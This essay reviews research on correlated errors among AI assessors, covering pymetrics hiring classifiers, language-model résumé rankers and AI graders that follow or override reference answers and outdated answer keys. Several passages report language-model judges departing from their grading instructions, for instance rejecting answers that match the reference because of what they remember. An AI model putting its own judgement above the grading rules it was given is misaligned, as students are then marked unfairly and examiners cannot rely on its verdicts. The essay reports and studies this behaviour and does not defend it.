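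*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested these predictions by having 20 real language models rank 60 résumés for 30 jobs. Most of them held. When every firm used the same model, firms got the worst hires and the applicants who were hired got the jobs they liked best. But firms did best when they used the newest model from each of five companies. Those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so it tests the principle more than it tests current products.

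### Combining many algorithms into one

Hedden and Raghavan accept that many independent algorithms together have more information than one of them. They also concede that polyculture is better at exploring, meaning trying unfamiliar candidates to find out how good they are, and they call this perhaps the most compelling objection. If the first few recruiters scroll past somebody's profile, a platform may treat that as a sign of low quality and stop showing it. The platform then never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. This is the point in their paper closest to the worry about past consensus, since an early judgement can survive just because nobody tests it again.

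Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring with 100 candidates, in which firms always took whoever looked best on the evidence so far. Firms that started with separate evidence made better hires overall than firms that started with the same evidence, and left a better record of who the best candidates were. Algorithms can explore deliberately, by adding a bonus to the scores of candidates about whom little is known. When *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) tried this on a large American company's hiring data, the algorithm selected a more diverse group than algorithms that chose the highest estimates. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that employers would want such an algorithm, because each would be accepting a worse expected hire now for the sake of later ones.

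Their main answer is an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the scores of many. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, firms hired best when they all used the average of everyone's estimates. They did slightly worse with separate estimates, and worse still with one ordinary shared estimate. The average beats separate estimates because it uses every estimate of a candidate, while a market of separate firms in effect uses only the highest. In the simulation of repeated hiring, pooling all the starting evidence led to much better hires than either alternative, and to an equally good final record. In principle, then, firms can share a standard without losing the information in their separate estimates.

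Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that combining judgements is difficult in practice. With human hiring managers, somebody would have to ask every manager about every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of automating. Combining algorithms is easier, but they may need different data. One might use a personality test and another a candidate's social media posts, and a central developer may not think it worthwhile to collect both.

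An employer can cheaply send the same résumé to twenty language models and average their scores, but the models' errors overlap, which limits how much averaging helps. If the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the average of n models keeps a share ρ + (1 − ρ)/n of the error variance. On the résumés in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the correlation between models from different companies was about 0.65. Averaging twenty such models would leave 67% of the variance, and averaging a thousand would leave 65%. The true correlation is probably somewhat lower, because the researchers measured errors against human ratings, and any quirk in a rating counts as an error shared by all the models. Averaging also doesn't help if all twenty models are out of date.

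Where there is no ensemble, Hedden and Raghavan rely on competition. If a shared algorithm overlooks good people, a firm can profit by finding them some other way. Hedden and Raghavan cite *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026), which proves that when firms choose freely between shared and private rankings, the best achievable result is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this as close to optimal, which is generous because the bound allows half the value to be lost. Hedden and Raghavan say the loss can be much smaller outside pathological cases, and it was under 1% in the two-firm example with Ana, Ben and Cleo. The bound does rule out the unlimited harm that some critics seem to have in mind.

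### How inconsistent human assessors are

So far the comparison has been between one algorithm and many. But an institution that adopts an AI assessor usually has it do some or all of the work of human assessors, who disagree with one another a great deal.

The best figures come from school examinations in England. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) explains how Ofqual, the exams regulator, gets them. Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some answers and agree on a definitive mark for each. The exam boards then slip these answers into examiners' ordinary work, at a rate of about 5%, without telling them which they are. Ofqual uses the differences between the examiners' marks and the definitive marks to estimate how often a student would get the grade that the definitive marks would have produced.

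According to Ofqual's later report, *Marking consistency metrics an update*, the probability of a student getting the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one in English language and literature. The teachers' magazine Tes reports that the probability of being within one grade of it was above 0.95 for every qualification, and that consistency was stable between 2013 and 2017. A student can still lose a college place because of a one-grade error.

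Academics are no better at judging one another. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites an analysis of 48 studies of peer review in which the average reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It also describes an experiment in which new reviewers reassessed 150 grant applications to the US National Science Foundation and success depended "to a significant extent on chance". *Hiring as Exploration* reports a study in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé, and another in which recruiters at elite firms favoured people who shared their hobbies.

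Hedden and Raghavan note that human mistakes are not independent either, since interviewers tend to overrate attractive people and underrate those with foreign accents. But these shared errors may have only a modest effect at the screening stage. Bommasani and colleagues re-examined an experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, and found that the share of applicants rejected everywhere was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. Such experiments vary names and dates more than qualifications, so the firms had less to agree about than usual. Even so, the result suggests that ordinary hiring is closer to Peng and Garg's polyculture than its defenders might expect, and that a shared algorithm would be a real change.

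It is harder to establish how quickly human assessors change their standards. Ofqual (2025) counted around 73,000 examiner contracts and more than 17 million scripts for that summer's exams. In reply to a parliamentary question, Ofqual said that examiners have on average 20 years' teaching experience. Some of them probably still mark by ideas they formed early on, and a board that wants to change those ideas has to retrain thousands of people. But years of experience are only weak evidence of outdated judgement, and teachers learn new syllabuses.

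People can also disagree without any of them being wrong. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters who marked students' answers to economics tasks disagreed on most of the individual criteria, perhaps because they expected different things from a good answer. They agreed more about the total scores. Ofqual likewise warns that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark, and that its method counts differences between those marks as inconsistency. Where raters have different but reasonable expectations, a single grader ends the disagreement by applying only one set of them.

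Automation by itself does not bring consistency. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared the severity of twelve language models marking school essays, meaning how low or high each model scores in general. On Brazilian exam essays marked out of 1,000, the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. On a comparable scale, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as among trained human raters. If every school chose its own AI grader, a student's mark could depend more on the grader than it does now. For anyone who wants equal treatment, that is an argument for a single shared grader, or at least for adjusting different graders' scores to a common scale.

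### Grades and posts have no fixed number of places

The reassuring arithmetic about jobs holds only if the number of places is roughly fixed and nobody takes more than one. Hedden and Raghavan think that loans and university places roughly meet both conditions, but that film awards don't, because every jury could choose the same actor. Even there, they expect competition to help, since viewers would lose interest in a ceremony that repeated the last one.

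Examination grades mostly don't meet the conditions, because one student's pass need not take away another's and a student receives many marks over the years. Consider a case where each student writes ten essays and graders wrongly fail 10% of good ones. If the essays go to separate graders with independent errors, a good student fails one on average, and only about 1 in 6,800 fails more than half. If one grader marks them all and its errors come entirely from misreading certain students' style, 1 good student in 10 fails every essay. The number of wrong marks is the same in both cases, but the shared grader does much more damage because a student can recover from one bad mark and probably not from ten. Real graders' errors will depend partly on the student and partly on the essay, so the true share of good students who fail most of their essays will be somewhere between these two figures.

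Some examination systems do behave a little as if places were limited. Ofqual's *Summer 2018 GCSE, AS and A level exams* (2018) says that the regulator and the exam boards agree on how to predict results statistically from students' earlier attainment. If a new grader were harsher with everyone, results would fall below the predictions and the boards would have reason to lower the grade boundaries, much as the cutoff falls in Peng and Garg's model. That would protect students in general from harsher grading, but not a student whose kind of answer the grader misjudges.

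Competition is unlikely to help here either, because Ofqual's stated aim is that no board's grades should be easier or harder to get than another's, whereas a film jury gains by being different. The case for a common standard is also strongest in exams. Two students who hand in the same essay have a good claim to the same mark, and few people would defend the present odds in English by saying that they spread the bad luck among students.

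People who worry more about abuse than censorship have a reason to want platforms to share one good moderator. Suppose four platforms each wrongly remove 5% of acceptable posts and miss 5% of harmful ones, and users post the same thing on all four. With a shared moderator, 5% of harmful posts stay up. With four independent moderators, 18.5% stay up on at least one platform. However, a shared moderator also removes 5% of acceptable posts from every platform, while independent moderators remove only about 1 in 160,000 from all four, so a satirist whom one platform misunderstands can nearly always publish on another. People who mainly fear censorship should therefore want the platforms to use different moderators.

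## Do AI assessors at different institutions reject the same people?

Those examples assumed that assessors' mistakes are either identical or independent. Real assessors fall somewhere in between, and measuring where requires records of the same people at several institutions. Companies that sell hiring software almost never release such records. An exception is pymetrics, the testing firm that also comes up in the Workday lawsuit. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani and colleagues, May 2026) uses data that pymetrics provided on 4.2 million applications, which 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto the findings.

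### How pymetrics chose whom to recommend

Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short games on the pymetrics website. The games measure traits such as altruism, planning ability and willingness to take risks. A classifier turned each applicant's record of play into a score between 0 and 1. The employer saw "recommend" if the score was above 0.5 and "do not recommend" otherwise.

To train a classifier, pymetrics asked the employer for at least 50 people who already did the job, and used their gameplay as examples of success. The examples of failure were random profiles from pymetrics' own database rather than people known to have done the job badly. The classifier therefore learned how people in the job differ from people in general, and it recommended applicants who played like the employees. Even if an employer chose only its best staff as examples, they would still be compared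 with random people, some of whom might have been good at the job.

This is a nearly pure case of an assessor that takes past hiring as its standard. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that employers should regularly let a random group of applicants past the screen and see how they do, because "your algorithm is probably not changing at the rate that your work is".

On average, the classifiers did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for people to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. That is reasonable, but they could not observe whom the employers interviewed or hired, and some employers received finer grades than yes or no.

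Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics kept the results for 330 days. So someone who applied to a bank in March and a car maker in October did not play those games again, and the car maker's classifier scored the results from March.

### Rejection everywhere, compared with chance

Most people in the data (84%) applied to only one position. Of the 35,712 who applied to exactly four, 10% (about 3,600 people) got no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4% got none. That is only about 21 people, so the true rate for such applicants could easily be between 2% and 6%.

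To find the independence baseline, Bommasani and colleagues multiplied the rejection rates of each applicant's positions, then averaged the results over everyone who had sent the same number of applications:

baseline for k applications = average over applicants of (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ)

Here r₁ is the share of applicants to the first position who are rejected, and so on for the other positions. One can think of the baseline as how often three unrelated people would all be rejected if each applied to a different employer. The observed rate is how often one person who applies to all three employers is rejected by all of them.

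If every position rejected 41.8% of its applicants, four independent applications would all fail about 3% of the time (0.418⁴), and ten would all fail about once in 6,000 times. Real positions differ in how selective they are, so the true figure can be different. Suppose half of the applicants apply only to positions that reject 20%, and the other half only to positions that reject 63.6%. The average rejection rate is still 41.8%, but four independent applications would now all fail 8.3% of the time. A researcher who used the overall average would mistake the difference between easy and hard positions for agreement between classifiers.

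Bommasani and colleagues avoid this mistake by calculating the baseline from each position's own rejection rate. The observed rate of systemic rejection was still above this baseline for every number of applications they examined. A chi-squared test of the difference gave χ² = 18,481, which rules out bad luck as the explanation.

Connor Toups and colleagues, including several researchers from the newer study, had already used this method outside hiring in 2023, in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. Everyone in their data faced the same set of systems, so a single product of failure rates was enough. Job seekers apply for different positions, so the newer study calculates a separate product for each person.

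Some pairs of employers agreed because they used the same model. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that pymetrics had used for more than one company, so that 142 pairs of employers shared a model. Both employers in such a pair give an applicant the same score, so an applicant rejected by one is also rejected by the other.

But very few people applied to two companies that used the same model. Hardly anyone in the data experienced the monoculture "in which every algorithm is identical" that Dan Jurafsky, another of the researchers, describes in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026). Most people whom pymetrics rejected everywhere had been assessed by several different models, which shared the same games, stored results and method of training.

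### How many applications it takes

These people may have applied for the wrong jobs. Economists can't normally test this, because nobody knows what would have happened to an application someone never sent. But a classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through every model it could. They obtained results for 939 people and 495 models.

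No one in the data was blackballed by every client of the vendor. The least successful person got a recommendation from 52 of the 495, or 11%.

People apply for far fewer than 495 jobs, so someone could still be rejected everywhere they apply. If ten of the models, chosen at random, assessed the least successful person, all ten would reject that person about a third of the time. With 25 models, this would happen about 6% of the time.

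Bommasani and colleagues also simulated a more realistic search. They listed the models that had assessed each person, then added every model that had assessed anyone else assessed by one of those models. Someone who applied to be an analyst at one bank might have other banks' models on their list, but probably not a warehouse's. The average list grew from 1.23 models to 145. They then drew applications at random from each list and counted how often all the applications drawn were rejected.

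If the decisions were independent, ten applications would be enough to bring the chance that all of them are rejected below 0.1%, but with the real models it took 25. An applicant who passes has only reached the pile that a human recruiter looks at.

### Racial gaps in particular jobs

A shared vendor might also disproportionately reject the same racial groups at every institution it serves. American regulators use the four-fifths rule to decide what to investigate. They look for adverse impact, which means that one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's and the difference is too large to be chance.

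Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from White people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the vendor passes the rule on pooled figures, as its own researchers had found earlier. But the rule applies to individual jobs, and testing each position separately changes the results.

| Group | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one |
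|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Asian | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Hispanic | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| White | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1.1% |

If these positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. The true number is probably higher, because around 60% of applicants did not state their race and the researchers had to leave out positions with few who did. (Stanford's summaries of the study give 26% as the share of Black *applicants* affected. It is the share of their applications.)

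Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, explains the discrepancy with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. The table suggests that dilution matters more than cancelling, because if large biases in both directions were common, more than four positions would show adverse impact on White applicants. As an example of dilution, suppose a tool recommends 58% of both groups for nine positions, but for a tenth it recommends 58% of White applicants and only 35% of Black applicants. The pooled rate for Black applicants is then 55.7%, which passes the rule easily even though the tenth position fails it badly.

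Nobody knows what causes the gaps, and Smith quotes Bana as saying that the study has no causal evidence. The games do not ask for a name or a race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Bana has two plausible guesses. The first is that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game tests risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and a friend told her that risk looks different to somebody living near the poverty line. The second is that the gaps come from the training examples, because the firms' current staff are probably not very diverse.

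The table is partly reassuring about whether the same people are rejected everywhere. About nine in ten of the positions with enough data showed no adverse impact on Black applicants, so someone treated unfairly when applying for one position could usually find others where they would not be, even with the same vendor. But they would need to know which positions those were, and neither the vendor nor the employers published that.

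### Other reasons for repeated rejection

The excess over the baseline is real, but it does not show that the algorithms made mistakes. Some people are less suited to most of the jobs they apply for, so even completely separate employers would reject the same people more often than the baseline predicts. This is because the baseline is calculated as if everyone who applies to a position were equally likely to fail.

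It takes surprisingly little of this to produce the main result. Suppose that each employer has its own recruiter and that the recruiters never share information. Half of the applicants are well suited to the work, and each recruiter rejects them 16.8% of the time. The other half are less suited, and each recruiter rejects them 66.8% of the time. The average rejection rate is 41.8%, the same as in the pymetrics data. Of the people who apply to four employers, the share rejected by all four is

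½ × 0.168⁴ + ½ × 0.668⁴ ≈ 10.0%,

which matches the observed figure without any shared algorithm.

In this example, any two employers' decisions about the same person have a correlation of about 0.26. Academic peer reviewers, who are rarely considered a monoculture, had an average reliability of 0.34 in the analysis of 48 studies mentioned earlier. The two numbers measure slightly different things, and reviewers judge the same manuscript while employers fill different jobs. Still, the pymetrics models seem to have agreed with one another about as much as independent human experts do.

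The example is less accurate for people with ten applications. It predicts that 0.9% of them would fail everywhere, but 4% did. This may be because real applicants vary more than two types allow. It may also be because people who find a job stop applying, so those who reach a tenth application are disproportionately people who failed the first nine. Both explanations are possible whether or not the algorithms are flawed.

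Because pymetrics stored game results, a person who had a headache on the day of the games, or misunderstood the instructions, had the same result sent to every pymetrics employer they applied to for most of a year. This would also push the observed rate above the baseline, though it has nothing to do with anyone's suitability. It is a fair point for critics of monoculture, because separate tests at each employer would have given the person a fresh start. But letting people play again would help more than Creel and Hellman's remedy of choosing at random among classifiers, which would not do much if all the classifiers used the same game results.

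As evidence that ordinary hiring lacks this pattern, Bommasani and colleagues use the experiment mentioned earlier, in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent employers 83,000 applications from invented applicants. The observed rates stay close to the baseline.

| Applications per invented person | Number of invented people | Expected to fail everywhere if employers are independent | Failed everywhere |
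|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 405 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Kline's team wanted to measure discrimination, so they designed the résumés to be equally appealing and varied features such as the applicant's name, age and club memberships. The firms therefore had almost no basis, apart from their prejudices, for rejecting the same applicants. The team also did not generally send the same résumé to several employers, so Bommasani and colleagues had to create "people" afterwards by grouping résumés that had the same name and the same values for those features.

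And prejudice on the scale measured in the experiment would not show up in the table. In that experiment, which Bone and colleagues also cite, the callback rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for White ones. Suppose that four firms had the same bias, each rejecting 75% of White applicants and 77.1% of Black ones. The share of applicants rejected by all four would rise from 33.45% to 33.49%, a difference too small to detect with 318 invented people.

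So the comparison doesn't establish that shared algorithms are worse than human recruiters. The employers in it judged nearly interchangeable people, while the pymetrics applicants ranged from warehouse workers to directors on several continents. A fair test would follow real applicants through human screening at many firms.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that this difficulty is general. Whether researchers find a monoculture depends on how much agreement they expected and on which systems and people they include. The pymetrics data would show less excess agreement against a baseline that allowed some applicants to be harder to place. But such a baseline could also understate it. If every model wrongly marks down the same person, a researcher who sees only those models may conclude that the person is a weak candidate.

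Telling whether these rejections were mistaken requires a measure of quality that does not come from the models. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have none, so they do not know whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well. Bana's proposal to let a random group through would supply that evidence, but only employers and vendors can carry it out. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. If Hedden and Raghavan are right about fixed vacancies, even a proven excess of mistaken rejections would not mean that more people are out of work in total.

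### Language models often make the same mistakes

The pymetrics records end in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, and cover game-based assessments. An employer today is more likely to have a language model read résumés. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covers models up to 2024, provides the best evidence of how alike such models are. Many of its questions have a correct answer, which is an advantage over the hiring data.

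The researchers used two public collections of multiple-choice results and looked only at cases where both models in a pair were wrong. In the larger collection, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In the other, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks.

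Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Comparisons between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more mistakes. So did accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. In the second collection, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both got wrong. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimate is about 74%.

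A second product bought as a check on the first may repeat its errors. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X, a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, or about 22% of all the questions. The researchers know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

They found the same tendency in the models' ratings of résumés. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. For two that were both one standard deviation more accurate, it was about 0.74. Coming from the same company added only 0.02, which could be chance, so the employer's choice of supplier mattered less than one might expect. If employers each independently buy the best model they can find, they may end up with something close to a monoculture without anyone planning it. Models have improved a great deal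 since 2024, and if the pattern has held, the leading ones now share more of their remaining mistakes than the models tested did.

In one simulation, 20 firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When every firm used a different model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none.

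As with pymetrics, the exclusion rate alone does not show whether the firms share mistakes or good judgement. A lottery does best by that measure, and 20 firms that all ranked the applicants perfectly would do worst, because they would all interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75%.

In the researchers' simulated labour market, where each person can accept only one job, sending more applications helped less when firms shared a model. With random rankings, an applicant who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as one who sent a single application. When every firm used the same model, the applicant who sent 30 was only about twice as likely. This is good for people without the time or money to apply widely, as Peng and Garg's theory predicted, but bad for anyone the model underrates, because the usual advice after a rejection is to keep applying. Bana gives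 this advice too, but warns that more applications through the same system won't bring a new evaluation.

### Graders from one company

Shared errors affect grading more directly, because a model that marks an answer may rely on what it would have answered itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested this by having one model judge the multiple-choice answers of others. When the judge would have made the same mistake, it marked the wrong answer as right. The judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks right answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself.

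Jukiewicz (2025), in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, had 18 models mark 6,081 student answers from four years of an introductory programming course. Each model had to work out its own solution, compare it with the student's, and mark the student's as correct (1 point), almost correct (half a point) or incorrect (0). Models from the same company again tended to mark in similar ways, and the 18 fell into six groups with distinct marking styles.

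A student who thinks one company's grader has misjudged a program should therefore expect limited help from another of that company's models. Although these models mark in similar ways, they differed widely in severity, so they may not fail the same number of people.

| Company | Most lenient model, share of answers given 0 | Harshest model, share of answers given 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 3.5, 21% | Claude Opus 4.1, 47% |
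| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Chat, 32% | DeepSeek Reasoner, 59% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 35% | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 53% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini, 23% | GPT-4.1 nano, 69% |

Two schools could both use OpenAI models for grading and still fail very different numbers of students. The weakest programs would probably get 0 from either model, while whether a middling one passed would depend on which model the school used. Schools that want equal treatment need to agree on a model version and a pass mark.

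Switching to another company's model would not have restored the teachers' standard either. Each of the 18 models gave lower marks on average than the teachers. Jukiewicz also found that the models agreed closely with their own consensus but only moderately with the teachers. A student who lost marks when a model replaced the teacher would therefore probably have lost them with any of the four companies' models. The models were not necessarily wrong, since the teachers may have been generous to students they knew.

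## Do AI graders mark correct new answers wrong?

Until the end of 2024, a German tenant who objected to a landlord's notice on grounds of hardship had to send a signed letter. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. A law student would therefore be right to say that an objection emailed in February 2025 was valid, but if an AI grader's training text ends in 2024, that text will mostly contain the old rule. The example comes from *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a test of language models on amended German law.

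If the examiner supplies only a rubric, the grader has to rely on what it learned in training and will probably mark a correct new answer wrong. The examiner may also supply a reference answer for the grader to treat as correct, but this can conflict with what the grader learned. The student then loses the mark if the reference is current but the grader relies on its training, or if the reference is outdated and the grader follows it. A grader that followed the reference more reliably would help the student in the first case and hurt them in the second.

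### Graders that overrule the reference answer

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI graders, usually called judges, override the reference answer. It tested thirteen models on four public question sets covering general knowledge, facts about particular people and things, school science, and facts that may change.

For each question, they replaced the true reference answer with a false one. In one science item, the true reference is that Iceland is made up of a series of volcanoes, and the false one has "glaciers" instead. The judge marked two answers, "volcanoes" and "glaciers", under each reference. It was told to mark by the reference, so under the false one it should have accepted "glaciers" and rejected "volcanoes". Accuracy is the share of these verdicts it got right.

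On the science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the true references to 49.8% with the swapped ones. A judge that marked purely from memory would have scored close to zero. GPT-4o scored about half because it rejected 86% of the answers that matched the swapped reference and about the same share of those that matched the truth. In effect, an answer had to match both the reference and the model's memory.

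Those swaps were random and often absurd. When Lee and colleagues instead used plausible false answers that none of the thirteen judges believed, GPT-4o's score fell only from 99.1% to 77.1%. It still rejected 40% of the answers that matched the reference.

GPT-5 hardly had the problem. Its accuracy on the science questions fell from 97.6% to 95.3% with random swaps and from 99.4% to 98.1% with plausible ones. Training a model to reason before it answers may explain this, but size does not, since larger models were sometimes worse than smaller ones in the same family. The ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, accepted 82% of the science answers that matched a plausible false reference, and the reasoning version accepted 97%. Merely asking GPT-4o to reason step by step helped a little with plausible swaps but made it worse with absurd ones, because it used the extra steps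 to explain why the reference was wrong. Telling it to use only the reference narrowed the gap for plausible swaps from 22 points to 20.

To check that memory was the cause, Lee and colleagues took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the official one, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The gap almost vanished, so the judges could follow an altered reference that agreed with them. But they followed the official reference about equally well, even though it contradicted them on these questions, which complicates the memory explanation. Perhaps models tend to depart from the official answer when they are unsure, or when two answers are defensible. For example, GPT-4o answered "secularism" where the official answer was "separationism".

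A grader therefore seems to follow its memory over the reference mainly when that memory is strong. Consistent with this, the swaps did the least harm on questions whose answers change quickly. A grader is more likely to follow the reference on this year's champion than on a fact that stood for decades and then changed, such as the number of planets.

A false reference is only a stand-in for a changed fact. Iceland has not become a series of glaciers, and a human marker who found that claim in the marking scheme might also refuse to apply it. Real revisions have reasons behind them, and people often discuss them in print before they take effect, so a grader may accept them more readily than these swaps.

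### Are stronger models more stubborn?

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) warn in *Task Matters* that the most capable models may be worse judges when the reference contradicts their training knowledge.

Their direct evidence on judging is limited to 50 examples graded by GPT-4o. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.90. In one of the disputed cases, a model had read a passage recommending sandpaper and motor oil for toothache and repeated the advice. The reference answer was only that one can treat toothache at home. GPT-4o understandably broke the grading rules by marking the response wrong because the advice was dangerous.

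The warning about stronger models is based on Sun and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.2, which measured how well it answered questions rather than how well it marked answers. When told to answer only from a passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than if the passage agreed with it. When told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it scored 89% if the passage agreed with its memory, 72% if the passage contradicted it implausibly and 34% if the contradiction was plausible.

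So GPT-5.2 ignored absurd text but followed plausible text, even when instructed to ignore it. A judge with that weakness would be more likely to accept a realistic new reference, which is roughly what Lee and colleagues found with GPT-5. The type of task probably matters too, since contradictions made little difference when models only had to copy a sentence from the passage, and checking a short answer against a reference is closer to copying than to reasoning. Both studies can be right about what they measured. The prediction that better models are more likely to reject new references when judging doesn't follow for short answers, though it might still hold for essays, where there is no single line to compare.

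### A student who cites a revised guideline

Suppose a medical exam asks when a 42-year-old woman at average risk should begin regular mammograms. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel whose advice many American doctors follow, recommended screening every two years from age 50 and left earlier screening to individual choice. In 2024 it lowered the starting age to 40. A student who writes "now, and every two years" is correct under the current guideline.

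The table is a rough guide to how often a grader might mark that answer wrong, since nobody ran Lee and colleagues' experiment on this guideline. The percentages show how often GPT-4o and GPT-5 did so in the experiment's matching conditions, with plausible swaps on science questions.

| The examiner supplies | Grader remembers only the 2016 advice | Grader remembers the 2024 advice |
|---|---|---|
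| No reference | Probably marked wrong | Probably marked right |
| The 2016 advice | GPT-4o 99%, GPT-5 99% | GPT-4o 94%, GPT-5 96% |
| The 2024 advice | GPT-4o 40%, GPT-5 0.2% | GPT-4o 1%, GPT-5 0.1% |

With GPT-4o, the student's mark still depends on how up to date the model is, even when the reference is current. With GPT-5, the mark depends almost entirely on the date of the reference. Even a grader whose knowledge includes the 2024 advice would fail the student 96% of the time if the examiner had left the 2016 advice in the marking scheme, because it follows its instructions.

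When a strong grader uses reference answers, outdated consensus is therefore more likely to persist in those answers than in the model. An institution can fix this by editing the answers, which is much easier than replacing the model, but somebody has to notice that they need editing.

### Old answer keys

Answer keys go out of date, at least in the question sets that researchers use to test language models. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took the time-sensitive questions from five popular sets and searched the web for the current answers. Between 24% and 64% of the answers in the keys no longer matched. One set from 2023 still gave China as the most populous country, although India now has more people.

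Eight models then answered the questions. On 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and the question set, the model gave the current answer and was marked wrong because it didn't match the key. GPT-4o mini, one of the better-informed models, was among the most affected. The search found the right answer only about 90% of the time, so some of the key answers treated as outdated were probably correct. Examination boards write new questions every year, so the closer comparison is a school that reuses an old question bank.

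Could the grader notice for itself that its reference is obsolete? Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested something similar with internet standards, which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes as numbered documents and sometimes replaces with new ones. The judges checked answers that cited a replaced document. They had the titles, dates and summaries of that document and its replacement, and sometimes a line from a record of which documents were still in force.

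With a correct record, each of the four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 of the old documents as current. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With the incomplete record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
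| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Most of these judges could identify an obsolete citation from the documents, but stopped doing so when an official-looking record implied that it was current. GPT-4o did the opposite with the swapped references, probably because a model's answers about volcanoes are more firmly fixed than its answers about the status of a technical standard.

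The warning is an easy fix, and a school could put a similar sentence above its marking scheme. But with the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly labelled 8 of 48 valid older documents as replaced, up from none, because a newer document had amended them.

The study also included 48 answers that correctly cited the new document. In each condition, the judges wrongly said the cited document had been replaced or was not yet published for at most one of these answers. They raised some other complaint about 9 to 22 of them, which Shah and colleagues suspect was because the question used the old document's title. A student could have the same problem when using a new name for something the examiner still calls by its old name.

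### Revised law and medicine

A grader without a reference answer has to work out the answer itself, as the models did with the programming assignments. Tests of how well models answer questions about rules that have changed are therefore indirect evidence of how they would mark answers to those questions.

AI models do poorly on legal questions when they answer from memory. Prior and colleagues wrote 115 questions that turn on amendments made after November 2024 and gave them to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data ended earlier. GPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion 40% of the time and Claude 24%. Many of the questions had yes-or-no answers, so random guessing might have scored higher. Neither model got full marks for its reasoning on any question. Claude declined to answer 22 of the questions, while GPT-5.1 answered them all.

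Web search helped, but not reliably, raising GPT-5.1 to 47% and Claude to 63%. Reading the date in the question and giving the models only the legal text in force on that date worked better. Both models then reached the right conclusion at least 83% of the time.

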